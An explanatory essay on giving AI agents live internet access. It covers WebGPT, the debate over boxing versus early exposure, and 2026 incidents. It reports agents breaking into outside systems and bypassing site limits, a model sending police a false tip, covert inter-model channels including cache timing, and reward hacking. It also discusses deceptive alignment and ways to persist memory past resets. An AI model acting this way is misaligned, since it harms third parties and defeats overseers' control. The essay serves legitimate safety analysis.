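# Giving AI agents live internet access: the risks, and the argument for exposing weak systems first

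## How language models came to act on the live web

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and continuing until a task ends. A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software sends some of that text as commands to a search engine, a browser or a code interpreter and returns the results to the model, which is known as tool use. If the commands reach websites in real time, the agent has live web access and can change things other than its answer, such as a restaurant's reservation list or a stranger's server. These changes, called side effects, often affect third parties, meaning people or organisations that neither built the agent nor gave it the task.

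Developers have connected language models to the live web since 2021, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Some argue that weak systems ought to meet the real web early, while their failures do little harm. Others think the exposure itself is dangerous, and a third group would widen a system's access in stages, only as it passes a test at each one. The disagreement took on much more practical importance in 2026, when agents under test broke into outsiders' systems. In October of that year OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, decided to take the training and internal evaluation of their most advanced models off the live internet.

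### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday at seven, near the station, at a restaurant with vegetarian food. The software around the model, usually called a harness, puts the request into the model's input along with a list of available commands. The model writes a command, such as a search for restaurants near the station, and the harness runs it and adds the results to the input. The model then writes a command to open the second link, and the harness fetches the page. The model finds two vegetarian dishes on the menu and opens the booking page. So far the agent has only read pages, which has revealed a little about the user's plans to a search company and a restaurant but hasn't changed any record that anyone relies on.

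An agent booking a restaurant table can affect other diners before it confirms the booking. Some booking systems hold a table for a few minutes as soon as a visitor selects a time, so a click that looks like an inquiry makes the table unavailable to others. Typing a name and phone number into the form usually changes nothing until the agent submits it. Once the agent presses "confirm", the restaurant expects four people and may be able to charge the user's card if they don't show up. The agent then checks that the confirmation page shows Friday and perhaps emails the other three guests. The user can probably cancel the booking, but the emails will stay in the guests' inboxes.

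Commercial agents tend to stop just before the step that commits the user. In *AI in 2026*, Shivam describes an agent that searches for flights, compares them and fills in the passenger details, but completes the booking only after the user approves. Meta's personal agent, Muse, connects to the reservation service OpenTable and needs the user's approval for any financial transaction, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks*. That rule may not cover a free reservation, even though it still takes up a table at the restaurant.

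The loop does not distinguish reading from acting. The commands to open a menu and to confirm a booking are both short strings of text, but they have different effects when the harness carries them out. One practical way to limit an agent is therefore to limit the commands its harness will accept.

### Levels of access

The most restricted arrangement is an offline web environment, a collection of stored or simulated pages. A model can pick up false or outdated information there, and a user who acts on its answer may be harmed, but no outside system changes and the developer can restore the pages after every run. This assumes that the model can't get online through a flaw in the sandbox, the computing environment meant to isolate it from outside systems.

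With live search, text the model writes leaves the developer's machines. Usually the worst outcome is a page of poor results. But if the model includes a patient's name or an unannounced merger in a query, the search company now has that information, and nobody can undo the disclosure.

An agent that follows live links sends requests to every site it visits. Under web standards, a plain request for a page should change nothing, and most don't, but some links unsubscribe a reader or confirm an account when opened. A web address can also carry text, so an agent that composes its own addresses can send out private data without using a form. Unlike an accidental unsubscription, that leak can't be reversed. Any page may also contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that the agent takes it for an instruction.

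An agent that can submit web forms can post a review, open an account, order an item in the wrong size or file the same complaint with a city office four times. Whether anyone can undo the result depends largely on who receives the form. A shop may cancel an order within the hour, but a city clerk cannot recover the time spent on a duplicate complaint.

Inside a logged-in account, the agent acts with the user's own authority, so it can also do harm by sending mail, deleting files and spending money. Companies can still limit what it does there. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that Dots, OpenAI's continuously running agents, do background research through the user's connected apps when they have no task, but cannot send messages, change content or control the browser in that mode. Companies' other rules give a rough idea of which actions they consider hard to reverse.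 Dots need explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Anthropic's Claude Duet may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if the user approves, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*. Ordinary purchases are easier to put right. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), eligible purchases that Muse makes through Link, a payment service built by Stripe, come with free returns and cover for lost or damaged items. These protections do not help someone whose confidential file the agent has mailed to the wrong address.

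An agent has the widest access when it can run code with a network connection, because it is no longer limited to a fixed set of commands. Its programs can send any request the network allows, including logins and form submissions, and can repeat it thousands of times. They can overload a small site, guess passwords or install software on somebody else's machine. An owner who finds out can wipe the machine but cannot make copied data secret again. In *From model to agent*, OpenAI's account of how it gives models a computer to work with, Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam count safe network access among the practical problems of building agents. Long runs add to the difficulty. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) advertises infrastructure that keeps agents running for days, far longer than anyone is likely to watch.

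### Four settings

A model may have internet access during training, during testing by its developer or an outside evaluator, while the developer's staff use it for their work, and after public release. The same access carries different risks in each case.

Much of agents' training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that score well. There are too many attempts for people to read them all, and no user has asked for the results. If an action with a harmful side effect raises the score, the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

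To find out the most a model can do, evaluators may set it tasks such as breaking into computers, and may switch off safeguards that the public version would have. OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government health website and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during what Business Standard calls internal testing.

Internal use is closer to ordinary use because it involves real accounts and photographs. In April 2026, Meta delayed Muse to make it more secure. Employees were still reporting serious flaws in the week of its September launch, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). One agent, asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, bypassed its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos.

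Public release brings more users and more varied use. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in two weeks, according to The Indian Express. Companies also design their approval prompts for public use. A training run usually has no user to respond to those prompts, so a safeguard that depends on the user's consent offers no protection there.

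### WebGPT

*WebGPT*, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2021, is the first detailed account of a language model navigating the live web on its own. Facebook's AI researchers had connected a model to a search engine some months earlier, but that model only wrote a query and received a batch of documents. OpenAI's model could choose what to do after each result.

The model used a text-only browser. At each step it received a new written summary with the question, the passages it had quoted so far, its past actions, the part of the current page around the cursor and the number of actions left. It had no memory of earlier steps beyond this summary. It then had to issue one command: send a query to Microsoft Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage as a reference, or stop. Any other text used up a turn and did nothing. When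 the browsing ended, the model composed an answer from the quotations.

The system used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in three sizes of up to 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could not reliably produce commands in the required format, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. Most of the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum on Reddit. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person judged which of two answers was better, and used most of them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgements. The reward model gives each answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), so a lead of one point corresponds to about 73%.

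Nakano and colleagues used the reward model's score in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, with a penalty that grew as the model drifted from the version trained to imitate people. The second needed no further training. The model produced up to 64 answers to the same question, and the reward model picked the best. People preferred answers chosen this way to the imitation model's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. They also preferred them to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the second method did better partly because repeated attempts let the model visit many more websites and then judge what it had found. With a limit of 100 actions per attempt, the model could take up to 6,400 actions on the live web to answer one question.

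WebGPT had live web access during training as well as in use, and OpenAI treated the risks of training separately from those of deployment in its summary of the project. Nakano and colleagues give the example of a model that could submit forms and so edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had ever done this, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior once the model happened on it. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend, and here it would harm Wikipedia's other readers. An editor could restore the old text only after noticing the change. The incentive was real because people judged WebGPT's answers by their references, and Nakano and colleagues already saw early signs that the model chose references for their power to convince.

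OpenAI's researchers nevertheless rated the risk from side effects as very low. WebGPT could only query Bing and follow existing links, so it could not directly edit anything, and escaping those limits would take abilities far beyond its own. They cited a science-fiction novel, Max Harms's *Crystal Society*, for the idea of such an escape, which suggests how remote it seemed. But they conceded that queries and existing links can also have side effects, which weakens the first reason. The low rating therefore depended mostly on GPT-3's limited abilities, and later models would be more capable.

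Nakano and colleagues wrote that as models become more capable, the burden of proof that web access is safe should grow, "even at train time". They proposed tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early. Safety researchers have since disputed whether OpenAI should have put even such a weak model online.

### From WebGPT to always-on agents

WebGPT could not fill in forms, and products that could do so became widely available about three years later. In October 2024 Anthropic released a trial feature called computer use, which lets Claude read screenshots and respond with mouse movements and keystrokes. OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025 and could fill in forms and place orders in a cloud browser. Its successor that summer, ChatGPT agent, could also work in sites where the user had logged in, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own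 computer*. Users still started every task, as Isa Fulford of the ChatGPT agent team noted in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, where she said that future agents should act unasked. Such agents reached a mass market in September 2026. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, which has its own cloud computer and browser and, Meta says, keeps working after people close the app. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September, with connections to more than 4,000 apps, and on 21 October Anthropic opened a waitlist for Claude Duet to subscribers in the United States, according to its *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide and added a wallet for purchases, each of which the user must approve, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT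 Subscribers*. OpenAI also said that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission a user had already given, though they would still check before important actions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Fewer requests make Dots less tiresome to use but also give the user fewer chances to catch a mistake.

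## The case for exposing weak systems early

Advocates of early exposure assume that agents will eventually reach the live web, and argue that developers should learn how agents fail there while the agents are too weak to do much damage. When a clumsy agent submits the wrong form, its developer finds out where the harness needs a check and what the logs are missing. A developer that keeps its models offline for years and then connects a very capable one has to learn the same things from a system whose first mistake could be serious. Researchers worked out much of this argument while defending WebGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used versions of it to explain their product releases.

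### Letting AI out of the box

To safety researchers, "boxing" an AI means cutting it off from the outside world so that it can't do harm there. Some of them worried that WebGPT would encourage other groups to stop boxing their models. Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT project at OpenAI, answered that worry in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, a post about why the project existed.

Hilton wanted to build a language model that rarely commits "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the model could have recognised as such. He saw this as practice for the harder problem of getting artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people at most intellectual work, to do what its developers intend. Web access helped with the practice problem because a model that retrieves pages can give references, which people can use to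 check its claims.

Hilton's first argument is that restricting a model's access to the outside world gives less protection as the model becomes more capable, because it needs less access to cause harm. GPT-3 could probably have done little damage even with a browser that submitted forms, whereas a model skilled at finding software flaws might do a good deal through the web addresses it chose to visit. A developer therefore has to restrict a capable model's access heavily to gain much safety, which makes research slower and more expensive. Hilton considers these drawbacks hard to justify.

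Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accepted every step of Hilton's argument except the last and reached the opposite conclusion. He replied that developers should restrict access severely and put up with the inconvenience. The two disagree about how that inconvenience compares with the danger, and Hilton doesn't estimate either. Hilton's argument is also weaker for models of middling ability, since a partial restriction might still prevent most of the harm they could do.

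The second argument is about the near future. Hilton regards early web access as an advantage if researchers assess the risks conservatively before they begin and monitor the model while it runs, because it exposes risks while the stakes are low, gives institutions practice in dealing with them and sets good precedents. WebGPT is a small example, since it led its developers to think about side effects and propose tripwire tests. A team whose model uses only stored pages has less reason to do this, and may have to do it for the first time with a much more dangerous system.

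Hilton also considers one way precedents could do harm. There may be a period when AI can cause serious damage but can't yet escape from a sandbox. Sandboxing would work during that period, so a habit of connecting models to the web would remove a real protection. He doesn't find this persuasive but says he would like to hear a stronger version. Much depends on how long the period lasts. Developers with no habit of sandboxing lose little if it is a few weeks, but if it is several years, they lose a safeguard when it would be most useful.

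Hilton advises careful thought before training models on tasks that "actually require real-world side effects". In ordinary use, 99.9% of the claims made without hedging by the assistant he hoped to build over the next few years would be free of negligent falsehoods, and 90% of AI researchers without special knowledge of the system would fail to elicit one within ten exchanges. The assistant would do any reasonable task through text interfaces, provided that the task didn't require side effects. An agent could read restaurant menus within that limit but couldn't book a table. Operator, Muse and Dots all go beyond that limit, so their developers need an argument that goes further than his.

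Hilton also says his research direction has an advantage over others if transformative AI is about 10 to 40 years away, developers build it with techniques like today's, and progress is gradual, which researchers call a slow takeoff. His other conditions are that making AI safe may take some new theory but not vastly more, and that our present picture of the risks is incomplete.

The speed of progress matters to the case for exposure because, as he explained to a reader, developers in a fast takeoff would be less likely to spot alarming behaviour, such as deliberate deception, before it was too late. The incompleteness matters because if developers already knew every way an agent could fail, they could write an offline test for each and would have much less to learn from the real web.

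### A weaker model with more access

Paul Christiano made a broader case in an online exchange with Habryka in 2022. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models before founding the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. Habryka didn't think GPT-3 was dangerous with a browser, but he feared others would follow WebGPT with stronger models. Christiano still thought keeping models off the web was a poor way to reduce the risk.

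Christiano compares systems that are equally useful. Suppose a firm wants an assistant that answers questions about tax rules. It can give a modest model a browser to look the rules up, or use a much more capable model that works from memory and reasoning alone. If both answer equally well, Christiano would choose the modest model with the browser. He thinks most of the risk of catastrophe comes from models that pursue goals in ways people don't understand, or that only appear to share their developers' aims, and that smarter models are more likely to do either. Removing the browser makes a model slightly safer but much less useful, and a developer who compensates with a smarter model increases the overall risk.

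This argument works best when developers choose between capability and access, but they have mostly increased both. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic now connect to users' accounts are far more capable than GPT-3 and have far more access than WebGPT had. If a company intends to build the most capable model it can regardless, keeping that model offline doesn't lead it to build a smarter one, so the comparison with a weaker, better-connected model no longer applies.

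Christiano also argued that relying on a box, meaning isolation from the internet, is unstable. A model clever enough to cause a disaster through the web could probably cause one without it, because it would have other opportunities inside the company, especially if it was helping to build its successor. A single leak from the laboratory could be catastrophic. He also worried that people who see web access as the main danger may tolerate a much more capable model as long as it stays offline.

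He compared the problem to being alone with someone who has a knife. Developers should build an AI that wouldn't stab them when they turned their backs, and if they can't, they shouldn't build it. Giving the AI only plastic knives adds a little protection, but it may make it harder to find out whether the AI would stab them with a real one.

Christiano accepts that developers should have several layers of defence, and he thinks some kinds of containment are worthwhile, particularly those concerned with the details of how a model is trained. He also points out that WebGPT was trained to win human approval rather than to produce untraceable long-term effects on the internet. His argument therefore does not cover, for example, an agent trained to maximise a shop's online sales, which could score well through effects on customers and competitors that no human judge saw.

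Christiano expected that reward hacking by a successor to WebGPT would do almost no direct harm and would reduce the overall risk. If such a model tampered with Wikipedia, an editor could undo the change, and researchers would have a documented case to study and to show to doubtful colleagues. One objection is that people who get used to small failures will come to tolerate large ones. Christiano knew this objection and thought it was sometimes right but often wrong.

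Christiano said he would see things very differently if WebGPT accounted for more than about 0.1% of the risk from everything OpenAI did. Habryka thought 1% was more reasonable, since 4 to 5% of the company's research staff worked on the project. They differed partly because Christiano was counting only direct risk, nearly all of which he attributed to training smarter models and releasing AI to the public. He agreed that including indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money, would move the figure back towards the project's share of the company's work. He could also imagine that publishing WebGPT had done more harm than good by attracting interest and speeding up the field, although he didn't believe it had.

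### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

Hilton and Christiano were mostly predicting what exposure would teach, but OpenAI had some experience of it. In June 2020, it began letting outside developers use GPT-3 through an API, which their software used to send text to the model and receive replies. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the nearly two years that followed. The company began with a small private trial, reviewed what customers planned to build, limited how much they could use the model, and studied new uses in pilot projects before allowing them more widely.

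OpenAI had expected people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation, a danger its researchers had studied since 2018. It found and stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products in bulk and acting out racist fantasies. The company had either failed to foresee these uses or had not expected them to be so common.

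One of OpenAI's safeguards turned out to address the wrong problem. People had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier disinformation campaigns, so OpenAI limited the length of the model's output. A pilot study then showed that the limit made little difference to how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts could be the greater risk, because they can spread misleading material or draw attention to it. More internal discussion might never have corrected this mistake, since the original reasoning was sensible and only the users' behaviour contradicted it.

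Published tests of language models were not much help either. Some measured only one kind of harm, such as bias about occupations. Others used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking the model to write freely. OpenAI developed its own measures of toxic text and classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as violence or harassment. It then used both to improve its models' training data, so the early system did make later ones safer, at least in that respect.

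Experience with the GPT-3 API is good evidence that developers in 2020 could not predict misuse very well and that real use corrected their predictions. It is weaker evidence about agents on the web. GPT-3 produced text, and a person usually had to post or send that text before it could hurt anyone. If OpenAI noticed the abuse, it could close the account. An agent's own mistake may damage a stranger's website before anyone can intervene, and closing the user's account afterwards doesn't repair the website.

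OpenAI also claims that it learned far more from deployment than it could have from research alone, but it had no comparable offline programme to measure this against. It published no figures on incidents, although it said it was looking into doing so. Better preparation could have spared the public some of the trouble. The company had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and hadn't filtered toxic material out of the training data as aggressively as it might have. It was also slow to respond to some misuse because it had no clear policy.

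A company is more likely to act on what it learns if customers will pay for the result. OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, for alignment research, but developers strongly preferred it to the original. Usage limits meant to reduce spam also helped customers control their spending. OpenAI acknowledges that safety and profit will sometimes conflict, for example when a more powerful system needs longer testing before it can go on sale. The people an agent harms may not be customers, so the company may have little commercial reason to protect them.

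### Learning from each release

By 2025 OpenAI had turned this experience into a general principle called iterative deployment, in which a company releases successive systems and uses what it observes to make the next one safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive suddenly. On that view it made sense to treat weak systems with extra caution as practice, and OpenAI initially held back its 2019 model GPT-2 for that reason. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it considers experience with the current system the best preparation for the next. OpenAI notes that people judged the release of ChatGPT differently depending on which view they held.

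OpenAI says gradual release lets people benefit sooner and gives society time to adapt, in addition to what the company itself learns. Time to adapt seems especially relevant to web agents, because outsiders have to do much of the adapting. A ticket seller has to decide how to treat automated buyers, and a bank has to decide who is liable when an agent buys the wrong thing. Neither can easily decide before agents arrive, and their experience with early agents may remain useful even if the developer learns very little.

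OpenAI qualifies the principle in two ways. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems", so it doesn't assume that a safeguard which worked once will keep working. It also expects that some models may be too risky to release despite their benefits. It would probably test these in secure settings, and it might limit them to trusted users or release only the tools an AI had developed. To help with such decisions, OpenAI refers to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. The 2025 statement itself sets no threshold for unacceptable risk.

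Anthropic gave a similar reason for releasing computer use in October 2024, when its models needed only the second level of safeguards in its safety policy. Later models might pose catastrophic risks that required higher levels, and the ability to operate a computer could make those risks worse. Anthropic judged it better to add the ability while the stakes were still low than to introduce it for the first time in a far more dangerous model.

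This extends Hilton's argument to agents that click and type, including the side effects he had approached more cautiously. It also assumes that strong models will eventually control computers. If developers could agree to keep their most dangerous models away from other people's systems permanently, practice with weak ones would matter much less. No such agreement existed in 2024, and a company that held back then would have had good reason to expect its competitors to release something similar, as OpenAI did three months later.

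The expected time available for learning has also shrunk. Hilton's approach was meant for a world with at least a decade to go. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI expected AGI to begin transforming the world "within a few years". A shorter timeline gives a company more reason to start learning at once, but fewer releases to learn from before the stakes become high.

### Failures that people can't ignore

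Early exposure may also produce what safety researchers call warning shots, which are failures serious enough to convince people that the risks are real. Executives and politicians can ignore researchers who explain how training might give an AI the wrong goal, even when the researchers demonstrate it in a laboratory, but a failure that costs somebody millions of dollars is harder to dismiss.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, illustrated the idea with an imaginary company that sells an AI cashier to restaurants. A customer discovers that the cashier gives him a free meal if he mentions a painful break-up. The company isn't worried, because it expects the system to adapt when people exploit it. Two days later the trick still works, the losses have reached millions of dollars, and human cashiers take over.

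After a few months the engineers find the cause. In training, the system could influence tips but not prices, so it learned to value a dollar of tips a hundred times as much as a dollar of sales. Customers who tricked it into giving them free food often felt guilty and left unusually large tips, so the cashier was doing very well by the standard it had learned. Safety researchers recognise a general problem, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong objective, and the example spreads through the leading AI companies.

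Shah contrasts this with a real case, in which a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race. He thinks that example greatly influenced researchers, but he usually reserves "warning shot" for failures with a significant economic cost.

The imaginary company learns from its mistake under favourable conditions. Its customers complain at once because they are losing money, but when a web agent damages a stranger's site, the person who bears the loss may not know which company's agent was responsible. The company also spends months investigating, and a real developer might have released a stronger model by then. Its engineers happen to find the correct explanation, when they could have blocked conversations about break-ups and left the faulty objective in place, or decided that the system needed to be smarter. Shah considers slow takeoff a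 major condition of his view and is much more pessimistic if progress is sudden.

People may also read too much into the absence of warnings. If a company builds a much larger model, critics might say that it may be deceptive and capable of taking over the world. The company could reply that progress has been gradual and no smaller disaster has occurred, so any problems will be manageable. Shah thought this response quite likely and said he would probably argue something similar, at least about the risk of takeover. The reply is reasonable if a dangerous tendency would have appeared in weaker models. Otherwise, years of uneventful use could make the company overconfident.

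In October 2026, after agents had broken into outsiders' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to take frontier training off the live internet. This fits the claim that visible failures prompt institutions to act, but by then the agents were no longer weak.

### The premises

The argument for early exposure depends on five premises about how agents fail on the live web:

1. Dangerous kinds of failure appear first in systems that are too weak to do great harm.
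2. The failures of weak systems stay small, for third parties as well as for developers and users.
3. Somebody notices these failures, traces them to the agent and tells people who can act.
4. What developers learn from weak systems still applies to stronger ones.
5. Developers could not learn the same things more cheaply offline.

The first premise is least certain for deception. A model might behave well until its chance of successfully escaping human control reaches 23%. If that chance grows by one percentage point a day, its developers see 22 days of good behaviour, and then the first failure they observe has a 23% chance of being one they can't correct. Defenders of early exposure reply that many copies of a model run at the same time and several companies will have similar models, so some copies would probably misjudge their chances and get caught. This helps only if the copies don't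 all wait for overwhelming odds and if people recognise the early attempts as attempts to escape.

The harm from failures depends on how many agents are running as well as how capable each one is. One duplicate complaint wastes a few minutes of a city clerk's time, but a popular agent that files duplicates for a hundred thousand users could stop the office from working. A trial with few users, like the private trial of GPT-3, limits this kind of harm, but it also gives rare failures fewer chances to appear.

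Failures that are harmless because a system is weak may also be less informative. WebGPT was safe largely because GPT-3 was so limited, and for the same reason developers may learn little from its mistakes about a model that can write its own programs and find weaknesses in other people's servers. The most useful system to expose would be strong enough to fail in the ways that will matter later but too weak to do serious damage, and developers may not know in advance which system that is.

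Assessing the last premise means comparing live access with the best offline test a developer could build. Simulated shops and mail servers can reveal many ordinary mistakes, and OpenAI itself proposes to study some dangerous behaviour in secure environments before it appears in real use. The live web is better at revealing failures that nobody thought to simulate, as the misuse of GPT-3 suggests. But a developer that counts only its own spending on computing time may underestimate the losses from live access, because it leaves out those of the clerk and the Wikipedia editor, who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

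## The case that exposure is itself the hazard

Oliver Habryka conceded that GPT-3 was too weak to be dangerous with a browser, but he objected to WebGPT because of where he thought it would lead. He thought the project amounted to reinforcement learning on the internet, and he could think of hardly any direction for AI research with worse immediate risks.

Critics of live access often don't separate two claims. The first is that agents on the web harm people now. The second is that building agents this way makes later systems more dangerous and developers less careful. After his concession, Habryka relies almost entirely on the second claim, so he could be right even if WebGPT never harmed a website.

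### Rewards for agency

Habryka was worried that WebGPT meant training a model in a setting that is full of permanent side effects and strongly rewards agency, meaning choosing actions over many steps in pursuit of a result. He thought "letting the AI out of the box" was the wrong description of this. Training a model that answers from memory adjusts it based on one piece of text, whereas training a model that browses strengthens whatever series of choices led to a good answer, and some of those choices may have permanently changed a website. Habryka expected this kind of training to make models more strategic and harder to understand, and to encourage deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

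Christiano had already pointed out that human judges decided WebGPT's reward. He replied that Habryka was comparing WebGPT with the wrong alternative. He argued that models that only learn to predict text would have to be much more intelligent before they could transform the world, and he considered them more likely to become deceptive for that reason.

WebGPT is also a mild example of what Habryka feared, because its most successful version used no reinforcement learning. His description fits later systems better. OpenAI's frontier models had live internet access during training until the company removed it in 2026, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

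Some of Anthropic's own test results from that autumn also fit his prediction. After a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report persistence, meaning Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The company is removing or repairing training environments that reward this, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. So training had probably encouraged the habit, but badly designed tasks could have done that without live web access.

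### Supervision

Habryka described a web agent's possible actions as basically unsupervisable. A developer who logs every command may see that the agent opened a link but not that the link cancelled somebody's subscription. If a supervisor finds out, giving the model a lower score may discourage it from doing this again, but it won't restore the subscription.

WebGPT was easier to supervise than this suggests, because it had only a handful of commands and its judges could see the passages it relied on. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is not limited to a short list of commands.

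Even a complete record helps only if somebody reads it. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026 and stopped all such tests the same day, after seeing signs that Claude had reached the internet. The earliest incidents had happened in April. On 18 July another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, Search Engine Journal reports. The police had flagged it as spam but still called the two-month delay unacceptable.

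Software may do this reading better than people can. Anthropic says that in testing, its new tools for detecting and blocking such actions stopped every reported case. But it already knew about those cases, and stopping an action that the tools' designers haven't thought of is a harder test.

### A memory outside the developer's control

WebGPT started each question with no memory of the last one. Some plans for getting useful work out of AI systems that developers don't fully trust depend on this lack of memory. Habryka recalled one from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which developers would box several AIs, make them compete, reset them periodically and encourage them to report each other. Resets make it hard for a model to pursue a plan over many runs.

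An agent that can write to the web can preserve information through a reset. If it posts a paragraph containing an unusual phrase on an obscure forum, a later copy can search for the phrase, read the paragraph and continue from there, even though the developer has wiped its own machines. Habryka thought it would be nearly impossible to prevent lasting memory once an AI had direct internet access. WebGPT couldn't post anything, so this was mostly a worry about its successors.

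Christiano replied that even under such plans AIs would have much better opportunities inside the company than on the web. He thought an uprising would be difficult mostly because of the other AI systems involved, and only slightly because of the box.

Events in 2026 partly support both men. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and entered outsiders' systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Models had also cooperated on little-known message boards, according to press reports summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). This is close to what Habryka feared. But ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI later had agents look for weaknesses in its sealed environments, and the agents found a way to communicate by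 changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. Disconnecting models from the web therefore removes one channel for communication, but a capable model may find others.

### The force of example

Habryka guessed that WebGPT would have most of its effect by being imitated, and mentioned that a company, Adept, seemed to be taking a similar approach. He also thought the project had done an unusual amount to bring powerful AI closer. He estimated that OpenAI's average researcher did this about ten times as effectively as researchers at rivals such as DeepMind, and probably 100 times as effectively as those at most AI research organisations. He offered these figures as impressions and didn't explain how to check them.

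One participant in the exchange saw Facebook's earlier search-engine model as some evidence that OpenAI was following the field, though that model was much more limited than WebGPT. Christiano attributed almost all of the acceleration to larger models and to products that bring in money and attention. He also thought that a world where powerful AI existed but nobody had yet put it to use would not last long and would not be especially desirable.

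Habryka thought it generally reasonable to look for risky behaviour as soon as possible, provided that researchers used strong safeguards and made clear that this kind of work should stop quite soon. He didn't think WebGPT had conveyed the need to stop. Nakano and colleagues had called for a growing burden of proof, but another company could easily read that as permission to continue for now.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that if a company gets everyone used to releasing models the moment they're ready, it affects other companies' decisions as well as its own.

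Companies can also set an example of restraint. According to InfoCom, OpenAI announced its restrictions on training in October 2026, two weeks after Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access. But both companies had just investigated incidents of their own, so the timing doesn't show that one influenced the other.

### Who should pay for restriction

Habryka thought OpenAI should accept the drawbacks of boxing its models because its main job was to lead the field and do the obvious things to keep AI safe. He feared that a willingness to drop precautions because they were burdensome would eventually cause human extinction. He also doubted that boxing was burdensome, because almost nobody else was training models so directly on the internet in 2022 and researchers could have given up that line of work without losing much.

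He also disputed Hilton's premise that only heavy restriction helps, since even a mild restriction might make it harder for a model to form an accurate picture of the outside world or learn how to manipulate people. Another participant used this point to reply to Christiano, who preferred a weaker model with more access. Intelligence has more than one dimension, the participant argued, and a developer might want a system that is excellent at its task but ignorant of anything that would help it seize control. But keeping a model off the live web only partly achieves this, because its training text already describes much of the world.

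Hilton asked for a stronger argument about the period in which sandboxing would still contain a dangerous AI. Habryka answered that many researchers are counting on such a period and plan to box AIs they don't trust and have them help with alignment research. Christiano denied that this was the main plan, and another critic could hardly name anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing. Habryka then quoted an OpenAI statement that models could do alignment research without unrestricted internet access. The critic read this as a claim that isolation would help during training, not as a plan to hold hostile systems captive.

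By 2026 isolation had become important to OpenAI anyway. In August it wrote that securing the places where it trains and tests models had brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. According to InfoCom, he told Fortune that separating data centres from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He meant a more complete separation than OpenAI's, which lets models browse saved pages. OpenAI now maintains that training and most testing don't need the live internet. This supports Habryka's view that the burden was bearable, although OpenAI first had to build a large stored copy of the web.

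### Problems that trial and error doesn't reveal

The argument for early exposure relies on trial and error. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the worst dangers arise where trial and error fails, because developers can probably fix a problem they can see, or at least avoid making it worse. He concludes that people trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe should focus on the problems that trial and error won't reveal.

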